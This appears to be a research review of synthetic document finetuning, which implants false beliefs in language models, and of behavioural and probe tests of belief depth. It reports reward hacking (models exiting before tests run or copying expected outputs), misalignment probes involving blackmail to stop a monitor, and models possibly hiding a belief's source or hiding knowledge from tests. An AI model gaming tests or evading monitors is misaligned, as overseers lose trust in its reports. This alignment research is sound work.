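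Slocum and colleagues tested which qualities of the documents matter by starting with a deliberately poor corpus. Its documents contradicted the universe context in places, supported the fact only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing. The researchers had Claude revise the corpus in several ways, each focused on a different weakness. Making the documents more consistent with the context or more direct in their support for the fact substantially strengthened the model's belief in the fact, while making them more realistic helped much less.

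Wang and colleagues had language models rate documents before and after the revision step in the standard recipe. The revised documents scored higher for consistency but lower for realism, yet they implanted the belief better. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents also made little difference.

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on plain informational passages that stated the fact directly, rather than in the form of a news article or other document. These passages worked less well than the same number of tokens of synthetic documents.

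Varying the documents mainly helps the model apply the fact more widely. Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, the corpus consisted only of paraphrases of the universe context. More variety hardly affected answers to direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved performance on indirect tests, such as estimating a quantity that depends on the fact through several steps.

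This helps explain why Wang and colleagues earlier found that training on 1 million tokens of paraphrased contexts worked about as well as training on 1 million tokens of revised documents. They compared the two using the test in which the model sees both contexts and is asked about the fact directly, so they probably missed most of the benefit of variety.

The training texts can be conversations instead of documents. Slocum and colleagues wrote conversations in which an assistant gives advice based on the false fact, such as baking tips that call for 450°F. Training only on the assistant's replies, as is usual in chat training, produced weaker belief in the false fact. Training on both sides of the conversation worked about as well as training on documents.

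### When the inhabitants are wrong

These experiments suggest that a world with mistaken inhabitants will be harder to implant, but neither group tested this by training a model on such a world. Their method works best when every document repeats one consistent story and supports it directly. The island needs documents that support different explanations, with sermons that blame the mist and ledgers that contain only indirect evidence for the well. This mix also departs from common practice. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), related work usually starts from a single specification or universe context and keeps the target content consistent across the corpus.

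The finding about consistency may not fully carry over. The poor documents in the experiment contradicted their universe context by mistake, while a sermon that blames the mist is to be expected given the island's context. A model could learn both that the islanders blame the mist and that people who use the north well fall ill, since these facts are compatible. But the model trains only on the documents, not on the context that reconciles them, so it could instead learn that the mist causes fever.

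A more serious problem is that thousands of documents could state the mist theory outright, while none state the true cause. If the trained model blames the mist, this may be because SDF implants whatever the documents assert, rather than because the model weighs opinion above evidence. The designer could measure how much this matters by training further copies of the model on increasing numbers of documents that name the well as the cause. The fewer of these documents a copy needs before it blames the well, the more the ledgers were probably contributing.

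Variety probably matters more on the island than in the original experiments, because the model has to reach the true cause indirectly.

The writing steps also need to change. The bug in Wang and colleagues' first version shows what can happen when a writer has no context at all. The model that writes the testimony shouldn't be given the real cause, so it needs its own full universe context, with the island's history, families and outbreaks as the islanders understand them. The revision step should use this context too. If the reviser is told about the well, it might "correct" the sermons or add the missing conclusion to the ledgers when it looks for inconsistencies.

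### Training once for many worlds

Standard SDF requires a separate training run for each version of the island. Prompt-conditioned SDF, the method from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, states each fact in a tag, so Sutradhar and Roger need only one run for many facts.

For each training fact, a language model writes a universe context, six to ten key facts and a list of 18 document types. A second model writes the documents in varied styles and lengths. Some state the fact outright, while others assume it or mention it in passing. After filtering, 200 to 500 documents remain per fact. The tag that states a document's fact is masked in training, like the fixed tag in the standard recipe. At test time, the researcher puts a new fact in the tag and otherwise uses the model as an ordinary chatbot.

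Some of the training data teaches the model when not to react to the tag. Documents about true facts keep the model from treating the tag as a sign of falsehood. Ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact teach the model to answer as it did before. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also has to be chosen carefully. At the two higher rates that Sutradhar and Roger tried, the model started to believe the false facts even when the tag was absent. If one model is trained on several islands, this could lead it to believe one island's facts when asked about another.

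The method works better with more training facts. On simple questions about facts that the model had never trained on, Qwen3-8B acted on the fact 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, an average gain of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase between 100 and 10,000. But these unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and results were lower on two public collections of false facts. Adding documents per fact helped much less. In a smaller test with 40 training facts, the share of answers that used an unseen fact without citing the prompt rose from 21% with one document per fact to 28% with 100 and 32% with 500.

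The main model trained on about 497,000 documents covering 1,025 facts. Sutradhar and Roger trained separate SDF models on 10,000 documents each, and at that rate 497,000 documents would have covered only about 50 facts. After the one training run, adding a new fact requires no documents or further training, which makes the method attractive for producing many variants of a world.

Beliefs from the tag hold up less well than those from standard SDF when a user pushes back. The model also sometimes treats the fact as something it was told, writing that "the provided facts" support its answer. To discourage this, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. The model then cited the tag less often, but they caution that it may have learned to hide the source without believing the fact any more firmly.

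Even after this step, the method did worse than standard SDF on every test for facts dated after the model's training data ended. The training data contains nothing about such events, so the model attributes them to the prompt. The same could happen with facts about an invented island.

A designer could fill the tag with the island's ledgers and sermons and leave the true cause unstated, so that the model has to infer it. Limited evidence supports this idea. After reinforcement learning, the method also worked for unseen facts written as news articles and policy documents. But those texts presented a fact for the model to accept, and the experiments didn't require it to choose between conflicting accounts. The model would also be reasoning from text in its prompt, so the result wouldn't show what it can work out from documents it saw only in training.

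## Behavioural tests of implanted beliefs

The simplest way to find out whether a model has adopted an implanted claim is to ask about it. Wang and colleagues did so in April 2025 with four measures. The first uses multiple-choice questions about the invented account. The second offers only two answers, one that fits the real world and one that fits the invented world. In the third, the model answers an open question, and a second language model judges whether the answer fits the true or the invented account. In the fourth, the model reads a true and a false account in full and says which is more likely to be real. By these measures, SDF implanted all but the most implausible claims.

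All four measures concern the claim itself, so a model could do well by reciting its documents. People usually also apply what they know. Someone who knows that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains will cook pasta for longer there, even if no one mentions boiling points. Slocum and colleagues kept three of the measures and added tests of whether the model applies an implanted fact where it is only indirectly relevant, and whether it defends the fact under pressure.

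### Twenty-four false facts

The 24 false facts fall into four classes by how strongly each conflicts with what the model already knows. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends.

| Class | Number | Example | Conflict with existing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | Contradicts basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four. | Sounds plausible but is wrong on inspection |
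| Before the cutoff | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections. | Contradicts news reports but not basic knowledge |
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days. | None in the training data |

The results for the last class are a poor measure of the effect of training. Slocum and colleagues started from real events that had been surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so a version in which the event never happened often sounded more likely than the truth. The original model already chose the false version much of the time. On open-ended questions, it also declined to answer in about half of cases because the events came after its knowledge cutoff, while the trained model declined in 20%. The reported rates exclude these refusals.

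The researchers implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B and compared SDF with two other methods. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions that a model reads before the user's question), each arguing for the false fact. The researchers kept the prompt that worked best when the model had to choose between the two full accounts.

For direct weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which treats part of the network as a table linking subjects to facts. It finds a layer that stores an association, such as the one between baking cakes and 350°F. It then changes the weights to link baking cakes to 450°F instead, restricting the change so that it barely affects how the layer handles a large sample of Wikipedia text.

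AlphaEdit is better suited to single facts like "The capital of France is Paris" than to stories, so the researchers had to break each universe context into single sentences with a short subject and object. A short sentence like "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding the missing words blurs the representation that the edit relies on. Generating more rewordings of each sentence didn't reliably help. AlphaEdit's poor results below may therefore reflect this mismatch more than a general weakness of weight editing.

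### Applying a fact without being asked about it

Slocum and colleagues use three tests to measure what they call generality. In the first, the model carries out a practical task that depends on the implanted fact, such as writing code for a smart oven. In the second, it answers a question about a consequence of the fact, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for its ovens. In the third, it makes a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation built from several guesses, of something like a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

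Prompted models and SDF models both applied the false facts widely, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. On practical tasks, prompted and SDF models did so at high rates in every class except the egregious one. Some effects extended to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. SDF models also gave the same answers to open questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all their training documents were in English.

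The published transcripts give examples of what counts as applying a fact. One false fact is that traders unconsciously choose prices that match Fibonacci ratios, a discovery credited to an invented Dr. Elena Marconi. When a user asked for help with an underperforming trading program, the SDF model built the effect into its code and cited Marconi's research. When another user asked what a finance degree should teach, the model recommended psychology courses and gave the Fibonacci effect as a reason.

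The Fermi example is less convincing. The user asked for the annual tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology with finance. The SDF model cited the false discovery and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited it but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the edited model, which didn't use it. One set of transcripts proves little, but the judge checks the reasoning for signs of the false fact, and these can appear without the fact changing the estimate.

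The tests also treat vague replies differently. For practical tasks, the judge is instructed to mark generic replies as ambiguous, and the researchers discard them. For questions about consequences, a reply that never mentions the false fact generally counts as agreeing with the true one. Suppose a model gives 100 replies, of which 30 rely on the false fact, 10 on the true one and 60 on neither. The first rule gives a belief rate of 30/(30 + 10) = 75%, and the second gives 30/100 = 30%. So a lower rate on consequences than on tasks doesn't necessarily mean that the belief weakens as questions move further from the implanted fact. It is safer to compare methods on the same test, where the same scoring rule applies to each.

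### Defending a fact under pressure

Prompting did about as well as SDF on generality, so the stronger evidence for SDF comes from tests that give the model a reason to abandon the implanted belief. One test adds a warning to the system prompt that the model was "just finetuned on something false", along with an instruction to answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief only slightly in SDF models but substantially in prompted ones. When asked about the Kansas vote, the SDF model still replied that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model went back to the correct answer, that voters rejected it.

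In the critique test, the model reads a reply that relies on the false fact and has to identify the error. SDF models usually missed it unless the fact was egregious. On the Kansas reply, the SDF model made a confused objection about whether courts were still blocking an abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model found the error and recalled that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. Models were sometimes better at spotting the error when told that another model had written the reply than when told that the reply was their own.

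A model can act on an egregious belief in one setting and reject it in another. The model trained on a false inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. The training had evidently not erased what the model knew about gravity, and the form of the request determined which law it used. Similarly, neither SDF nor prompting produced high belief in egregious facts in the test that shows the true and false accounts side by side.

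Slocum and colleagues also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the false fact over four turns. SDF models mostly stuck to their claims and often tried to persuade their opponent, while prompted models often gave in. However, the opponent in the published Kansas debate mainly attacks the logic of the story, asking how such a narrow vote could have such immediate legal effects. A narrow vote can have immediate effects, so the model didn't need a firm belief to answer this. SDF models also kept the implanted claim when facts about the outside world contradicted it, often replying that the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and accepting both the claim and the facts.

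Documents had more effect than arguments. In another test, the model worked as an agent with a web search tool that returned the full true account, and its belief in the false fact fell substantially. When the tool returned the false account to the original model, which had no implanted belief, that model moved towards the falsehood to a comparable degree for most types of fact. In this test, implanted beliefs were, like pretrained ones, easy to override with an authoritative document.

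### More time to think

A model that reasons at length before it answers has more chances to detect a conflict between an implanted fact and the rest of its knowledge. To test this, Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, which is designed to reason in writing before it replies, on six facts: two egregious, two subtle and two from before the cutoff. They lengthened its reasoning by asking for up to 30 steps, asking for increasingly rigorous analysis, telling it to think aloud for anything from five seconds to a full working day, or enforcing an exact number of tokens. Each time, they also told the model to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether it contradicted other facts.

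Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. Beyond that, the model only repeated itself. It switched between the true and false answers partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually switched to the true answer on egregious facts and to the false answer on plausible ones. In one example, the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was 450°F.

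This supports the claim that SDF beliefs are robust, but the test depends on whether the model can use extra time to question itself. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training for reasoning may not reward a model for criticising beliefs it holds firmly. A model trained to criticise such beliefs could behave differently. In model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the implanted facts at least as much as smaller ones did. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of Anthropic's post about SDF had no effect on how strongly it believed the implanted facts.

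### Predicting which facts take hold

The four classes rest on the researchers' judgement, so Slocum and colleagues also looked for a measure of plausibility that comes from the model itself. They first asked the original model to rate each fact from 1 to 10, but these ratings predicted the success of SDF only weakly. They then used the two-answer questions. If the original model gives the false answer probability p_F and the true answer p_T, the false answer's share is

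q = p_F / (p_F + p_T).

They averaged the logarithm of this share over each fact's questions and fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the belief rate after training from this average. For most tests, the curve explained about 60% of the variation among the 24 facts (r² near 0.6). A model's probabilities are therefore a better guide to how easily a fact can be implanted than the model's assessment of its plausibility.

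Part of this relationship is automatic, though, because the curve predicts the level of belief after training, not the increase. If the original model already chooses the false answer 90% of the time, it will score about 90% on the same questions without training on the documents. To measure how much the documents contribute, a researcher should also model the change in belief.

### What a prompted model can pass

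An independent replication of the April 2025 work casts doubt on the measures. The researcher trained Llama 3.3 70B on three passes through 10,000 documents about the false claim that honey spoils. The scores were fairly close to those of Wang and colleagues for egregious facts. A system prompt that only stated the claim scored badly on every measure except the multiple-choice questions about the invented account.

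The researcher then added ten worked examples to the prompt. Each stated something blatantly false, such as that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior, and gave an answer consistent with it. With these examples, the untrained model beat the trained one on all four measures. Compared with the models that Wang and colleagues had trained, the untrained model did better on multiple-choice knowledge and on choosing between two accounts, equally well on open questions, and worse on the two-answer questions. When simply told to pretend that the claim was true, it scored 100% on all four.

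Bayes' rule shows why this matters. Let "belief" mean that the model has adopted the claim and "compliance" that it is only going along with it. After the model passes a test,

odds(belief : compliance) = prior odds × P(pass | belief) / P(pass | compliance).

If a compliant model always passes, the last fraction can't exceed 1, so a pass gives no reason to favour belief over compliance.

The replication doesn't show that SDF models are merely compliant. A prompted model is given an instruction or examples to follow, while an SDF model answers an ordinary question with no hint that it should play along. Compliance could explain the SDF model's answers only if training on documents had taught it a lasting habit of playing along. That is possible, and researchers who use the measures to improve their methods could end up selecting for the habit.

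The tests that separate the two methods are therefore more informative than the original four. Prompted models lost much of their apparent belief after a warning, during a critique and in debate, while SDF models mostly kept theirs, except on egregious facts. Slocum and colleagues also used scenarios in which acting on the false fact would cause harm, so the fact conflicted with the model's training to avoid harm. For subtle facts and those from before the cutoff, SDF models stuck to the false fact much more often than models told to pretend.

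### When the model goes on learning

A belief also affects what someone learns from later experience. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief does this in a language model. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in how the task is marked. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned much more broadly, for example by cooperating with malicious users. Earlier researchers had found that if the training prompt describes reward hacking as acceptable, the model still learns to hack but doesn't develop the wider misalignment. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

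Jose and Stastny asked whether a belief implanted beforehand could replace that prompt. They generated about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their systems. The documents totalled 200 million tokens, ten times as many as Slocum and colleagues used per fact. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with ordinary web text, then checked for the belief with tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. The trained model expressed the belief much more often than the original in every setting, including under adversarial prompts and in debate. It also responded more favourably to examples of its own reward hacking.

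The next stage was reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The models had to solve 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so honest solutions failed. They could still pass by making the program exit before the tests ran, or by copying the expected outputs into the code. By the end, the models that learned these tricks used them nearly all the time.

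The implanted belief did not reduce misalignment. Jose and Stastny measured misalignment with an average of ten scores, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its own role. Reward-hacking models without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs, while those with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs and were worse on average on all ten components. An exact permutation test gave p = 0.008, the smallest value possible given the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five. Inoculation prompts, by contrast, kept misalignment close to that of models that had never learned to hack.

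SDF did influence later learning in a second experiment, where the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances that had no previous connection with it. Models trained on these documents adopted those stances once they had learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can create a new association but does not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and other bad behaviour. They suspect that their first set of documents may even have strengthened the old link, perhaps by mentioning reward hacking and alignment together so often.

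It is unclear how far this applies to factual beliefs, because "reward hacking is acceptable" is a value judgement and Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts. There is also no comparison with a model that acquired the same view in pretraining, so nobody knows whether a deeper belief would have protected the model. Still, the model passed the usual tests of belief depth in both experiments, and those tests didn't predict how differently it would turn out after further training.

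The island's people, ledgers and sermons are all new to the model, so the documents have little to override. But the model already links dirty water to disease, which is another reason to run the mirror world, where the evidence points to the mist as the cause.

### How far an implanted belief reaches

Slocum and colleagues found that implanted facts affected how models handled practical tasks and made distantly related estimates. A later study, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026), found a narrower effect in models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. The documents changed the sentiment of the models' answers to directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on practical tasks.

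The same work also tested models trained on conversations in which speakers expressed liberal or conservative opinions. The training again had less effect on questions further from its subject, but it did affect the models' behaviour on a practical task that measured gender bias. Stated preferences therefore seem to influence behaviour more readily than beliefs a model absorbs as facts from documents.

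The disagreement with Slocum and colleagues may come from what the tests require. A recipe has to include an oven temperature, so a model that has learned 450°F has an obvious place to use it. Facts about factory farming don't determine how to complete most other tasks, and someone could accept them all without changing their behaviour. If a model fails to generalise there, the belief could be shallow, or it could imply nothing about the task. A designer can avoid this ambiguity by asking only questions whose answers follow from the claim, as in the island's prediction test.

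Prompt-conditioned SDF, which states a fact in a tag, also produces beliefs that extend to related questions but are weaker in practical tasks. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger compared it with 25 ordinary SDF models, each trained on one fact. They counted a reply as belief only if the model acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On questions about consequences and on Fermi estimates, the tagged model came close to the ordinary SDF models for every class of fact except those from after the cutoff. On practical tasks, it cited the prompt much more often.

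The tagged model was weaker when users challenged the false fact. In one test, the question assumed the true fact, so the model had to contradict the user to maintain the false one. Ordinary SDF did better in every class. In another test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then told it that authoritative sources disagreed. The tagged model held out more often than an untrained model with the false fact in its prompt, but less often than ordinary SDF models. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the tagged model for not mentioning the tag narrowed the gap in the second test but slightly lowered its score in the first.

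However, ordinary SDF models lost the original model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones, even though their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning were unharmed. The tagged model kept most of that ability, and its test scores were also unharmed. Sutradhar and Roger measured the ability by asking models whether things were real or fictional. They took the average probability of the answer "real" for 24 real entities and subtracted the average for 24 fictional ones, so 1 means perfect discrimination and 0 means none. Some of the fictional entities were famous, such as Hogwarts, and others were names the researchers had made up.

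These models had 8 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for larger ones. If it does, some of the apparent depth of an SDF belief could come from a general tendency to accept invented things. Researchers can check for this by asking the trained model about false facts that appear in none of its documents.

### Why the same answers can have different causes

Suppose two models have trained on the documents about cakes. The first believes that cakes bake at 450°F. The second has learned what such documents say and repeats it in answer to any question about baking. Both would write 450°F into the code for an oven and use it to estimate a bakery's costs. In a debate, both could defend it with reasons from the documents. The SDF model defended the Kansas result largely with reasons from its universe context, such as the high rural turnout and the campaign's moderate message.

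Warning the second model that its training contained something false would expose it only if it kept a separate record of the truth and the warning made it use that record. A model that always consults its documents would ignore the warning, just as a model that firmly believed them would. Letting the model reason for longer has the same limitation, because it can spend the extra tokens working out what the documents imply.

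In all these experiments, the documents support only one account, so a model gives the same replies whether it believes the account or just reports it. On the island, predictions about the fever would reveal a model that only repeats what the islanders say, but not one that reports what a careful reader would conclude without believing it. The second model would answer every question as a believer would, so it could differ from a believer only in the computation that produces its answers.

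## How implanted claims are represented inside the model

Slocum and colleagues applied two truth probes to a model's activations to look for differences that don't show in its answers. The standard probe was trained only on ordinary facts, while the adversarial probe was also trained on some of the implanted claims.

### Standard probes

The training statements for the standard probe came from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts real entities into 14 categories such as companies, artists and plants. Each statement contains a description of an entity, two possible categories and then one of the two as the answer. For example, a statement describing a Colombian airline is true if the answer is "company" and false if it is "plant". Slocum and colleagues ran 200 of these statements through the edited Llama 3.3 70B and fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the final token in layer 35,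 a little before the middle of the network. The probe also worked on Marks and Tegmark's simple true and false statements.

The test for an implanted fact reuses the two-answer questions from the behavioural tests, combining each question with each of its answers to make a pair of statements. The implanted belief rate is the share of pairs in which the probe classifies the false statement as true and the true statement as false. For a pair about the false law of gravity to count, the probe has to classify the inverse cube law as true and the inverse square law as false. A probe that classified every statement as true would score 0%, and one that classified statements at random would score 25%.

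SDF models had high rates for most facts, except the most egregious ones. So for most facts, the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false after training.

But models that had only read a persuasive system prompt also had high implanted belief rates, and those models gave up many of their false claims under pressure. A high rate therefore doesn't show that a claim will outlast the prompt that introduced it. When Slocum and colleagues added the warning that the model had just learned something false, the probe's implanted belief rate fell more for prompted models than for SDF models.

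The high rates may also have a simpler explanation. In both training and testing, the probe reads the activation at an answer that someone has already picked, so it could be detecting whether the model would have picked the same answer. The two verdicts in a pair would then flip together, and the probe would add little to the model's own answers to the same questions. Statements phrased as ordinary conversation might have helped to settle this, but the probe transferred poorly to them. It often favored the false facts even in the original model, which had no implanted beliefs.

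### Adversarial probes

A model might represent an implanted claim as broadly true and still mark it as different from the rest of its knowledge. To look for such a mark, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B. They chose a smaller model to save computation, since 40,000 documents per fact comes to 1.6 million in total. They also collected 20 more facts but wrote no documents about them.

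They then trained a linear probe on layer 15 activations to separate true statements from false ones, using 59 of the 60 facts and testing on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. Because the training labels gave the real truth value of the implanted claims, the probe could use any linear feature that distinguished the false ones, as long as it still classified true statements correctly.

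The probe detected most of the false facts. The only ones it missed were among the most plausible: all of those dated after the model's knowledge cutoff, and three of the five dated before it.

The facts from after the cutoff are weaker evidence than the three from before it. The pretraining data contained news reports that contradict the three earlier facts, but no reports of how the later events turned out, so nothing in the model's weights marks the implanted versions of those events as false, apart from any general knowledge of what is likely. The sample is also small. For three out of five, an exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying proportion runs from about 15% to 95%.

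Slocum and colleagues call the facts that escape "linearly indiscriminable" from true ones, meaning that no direction in activation space separates them. Their experiment supports something narrower. In a space with d dimensions, a flat boundary can divide n points in general position in any way you like, provided that

n ≤ d + 1.

Activations in this model have 4,096 dimensions, so if each of the 60 facts were a single point, some direction would always separate the true from the false. A direction is therefore informative only if it also works on facts it wasn't learned from, and the learned direction didn't work on the most plausible ones. A probe trained on several hundred facts might find a direction that works on those too.

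### Why the implanted true facts are needed

Half of the implanted facts in this experiment were true, and 800,000 documents were used to implant them. The true facts were included because a probe trained without them can succeed by detecting whether a claim came from the implanted documents rather than whether it is true.

Suppose the model represents truth along a vector t, and training on synthetic documents leaves a trace along another vector s. Let both have length 1 and be at right angles. Suppose also that the implanted facts have taken hold completely, so the model represents all of them as true. Now consider a probe with direction θ = t − 2s:

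| Statement | Correct label | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | True | t | 1 |
| Ordinary falsehood | False | −t | −1 |
| Implanted falsehood | False | t + s | −1 |
| Implanted truth | True | t + s | −1 |

If the training set contains no implanted truths, this probe has perfect accuracy. It appears to show that the model internally represents the implanted falsehood as false, but the model's activations only mark the claim as coming from synthetic documents. Implanted truths reveal the mistake, because the probe classifies them as false too. In this example, implanted truths and falsehoods have the same activation, so no probe can separate them, which is the correct result for a model that believes both.

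The trace could come from the style of machine-written text or from when the model trained on it. Slocum and colleagues cite evidence that a model's activations linearly encode how recently it trained on something.

In a repeat of the experiment without the implanted true facts, the probe was better at catching the false facts dated before the cutoff, but it still mostly classified two of the five as knowledge. It also still classified all the facts dated after the cutoff as knowledge. The improvement suggests that SDF leaves a detectable trace.

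This version without the control is worth running for a different purpose, which is to test whether the model contains any trace that could reveal which facts were implanted. A capable model that knew about SDF might use such a trace to infer that certain facts were implanted, even if it had no other reason to doubt them.

### What the adversarial probe detects

Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what an adversarial probe responds to. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild a model's activations by adding a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many have a recognisable meaning, which researchers work out by reading the passages that activate them most.

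The researchers trained a new mass-mean probe on all 60 facts in the same 8-billion-parameter model. They then took the dot product of its direction θ with each feature direction dᵢ:

scoreᵢ = θ · dᵢ.

A positive score means that the feature pushes the probe towards "true", and a negative score means that it pushes the probe towards "false". They inspected the 20 features with the largest scores in either direction and found these main groups:

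| Feature responds to | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | Toronto as the capital of Canada | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported claims | Nuclear bombs don't exist | −0.29 |
| Hypothetical scenarios | A baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light | −0.26 |
| Normal or typical cases | Data that isn't an outlier | 0.34 |
| Classification and true-or-false labels | Answering "True" or "False" | 0.33 |
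| Traditional or cautious choices | A man who sticks to what he knows | 0.31 |

Features for false claims and for true-or-false labels are expected in a truth probe. The feature for hypotheticals suggests the model may represent implanted falsehoods somewhat like "what if" scenarios.

The features for normal and cautious cases are mostly unrelated to truth. Slocum and colleagues trace them to the surprised tone of the synthetic documents, so a probe can detect a false fact by checking whether the model associates it with surprise.

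If this explanation is right, the implanted true facts were an incomplete control. They control for any trace that all synthetic documents share, but not for a difference in tone between documents about true facts and documents about false ones. People and language models are both more likely to call baking a cake at 450°F surprising than baking one at 350°F. A better control would use true facts that sound as odd as the false ones.

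The analysis is limited because the researchers interpreted the features by hand from a modest number of passages, and because they examined a different probe from the one that produced the main results.

A probe that distinguishes implanted claims from ordinary knowledge isn't necessarily detecting disbelief. People often remember that they learned something only last week, or that it surprised them, and believe it anyway. Slocum and colleagues make the same point about their own results. One test would be to shift the model's activations along the probe's direction, as Marks and Tegmark did with theirs, and see whether the model starts to reject the implanted claims. If its answers don't change, the direction probably reflects where a claim came from rather than whether the model accepts it.

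### A stricter test with 100 facts

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations in a single layer, so the model could have information about which claims are false in a form that the probe can't detect. In the online discussion of Wang and colleagues' April 2025 post, one commenter proposed training the model itself to identify false claims. Researchers would teach it 100 false facts, train it to tell true from false using 50 of them, and test whether it can identify the other 50 as false.

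The commenter doubted that ordinary behavioural tests are reliable for powerful models that understand their situation, since such models might hide what they know. Training on labelled examples should get around this, on the view that a few are enough to make a model really try. The commenter expected the models in the April 2025 post would not meet this standard.

Adversarial probing also trains on some labelled implanted claims and tests on others. The proposed test is stricter, because fine-tuning can draw on every layer and combine information non-linearly, and the model could also reason in writing before it answers. A linear probe already detects most of the less plausible falsehoods, so a fine-tuned model would probably detect them too. The test would be most informative on the implanted claims that the probe missed, which a fine-tuned model might detect.

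As proposed, however, the test includes no implanted true facts, so a model could pass by learning to recognise the subjects of its synthetic documents. A fairer version would teach 100 true facts in the same way, train on 50 of each kind and test on the remaining 100. Guessing would then give 50% accuracy, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. An accuracy above about 60% would be good evidence that the model can tell its implanted falsehoods from its implanted truths. Even then, the model might be judging how odd each claim sounds, which is another reason to match the true facts to the false ones for plausibility.

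### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

Knowledge from pretraining is connected to other knowledge. Someone who learns that astronomers have found a new dwarf planet will also expect changes to the science curriculum. An independent researcher used probes to test whether implanted facts have similar effects. The researcher trained Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on documents about three egregious facts: the baking instructions, a dwarf planet called MakeMake II, and the claim that arithmetic results depend on location.

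For each fact, the researcher wrote 20 downstream statements, which the fact makes more likely without guaranteeing them, and 20 negations of such statements. A mass-mean probe, trained on Marks and Tegmark's Spanish–English translations, gave each statement a probability of being true before and after training. The table shows the average change:

| Implanted fact | Model | Fact itself | Downstream | Negated |
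|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Baking | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Arithmetic | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The dwarf planet claim is a poor test because the probe already gave it a probability of 0.94 in the smaller model and 0.85 in the larger one. In the other two cases, the smaller model's related beliefs changed in the expected direction, but its beliefs about unrelated matters, such as whether sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins, changed too. Some of the apparent inference in the smaller model may therefore be a general disturbance of its beliefs. The larger model's unrelated beliefs stayed largely stable, and its related beliefs changed clearly for the arithmetic claim but hardly at all for the baking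 claim.

The baking result seems to conflict with the behavioural tests, in which a 70-billion-parameter model used the false temperature in code and cost estimates. Model size could explain the difference, or the probe may miss a connection that the model makes only when a task requires it.

Training on false facts also narrowed the gap between the probe's scores for ordinary truths and ordinary falsehoods. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's average probability before training was 0.90 for obvious truths and 0.02 for obvious falsehoods, a gap of 0.88. The gap fell to 0.78 after training on the baking documents, 0.73 after the dwarf planet documents and 0.67 after the arithmetic documents, mostly because truths scored lower. Fitting a new probe after training didn't restore the gap, so a rotation of the truth direction alone doesn't explain the change.

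The researcher concludes that false content reduced the gap, since training on customer-service dialogues and on truthful assistant conversations left it intact. I am more cautious about that conclusion, because training on correct mathematical solutions also cut the gap, to 0.75. The damage also increased with the number of documents, which was 40,000 for baking, 60,000 for the dwarf planet and 80,000 for arithmetic. Large amounts of specialised text may weaken the truth signal whether or not the text is false.

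### False text in continued pretraining

SDF models train on documents that all support the false claim. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the share of false text instead. They continued pretraining four Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on short passages in the style of social media, encyclopedias, news, forums and academic writing. The false passages replaced a well-known answer with a plausible wrong one, such as an okapi instead of a zebra or a ball instead of a hockey puck. The training runs covered 52 such facts.

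They measured belief as the difference between two log-likelihoods:

ΔLL = log P(correct answer) − log P(incorrect answer).

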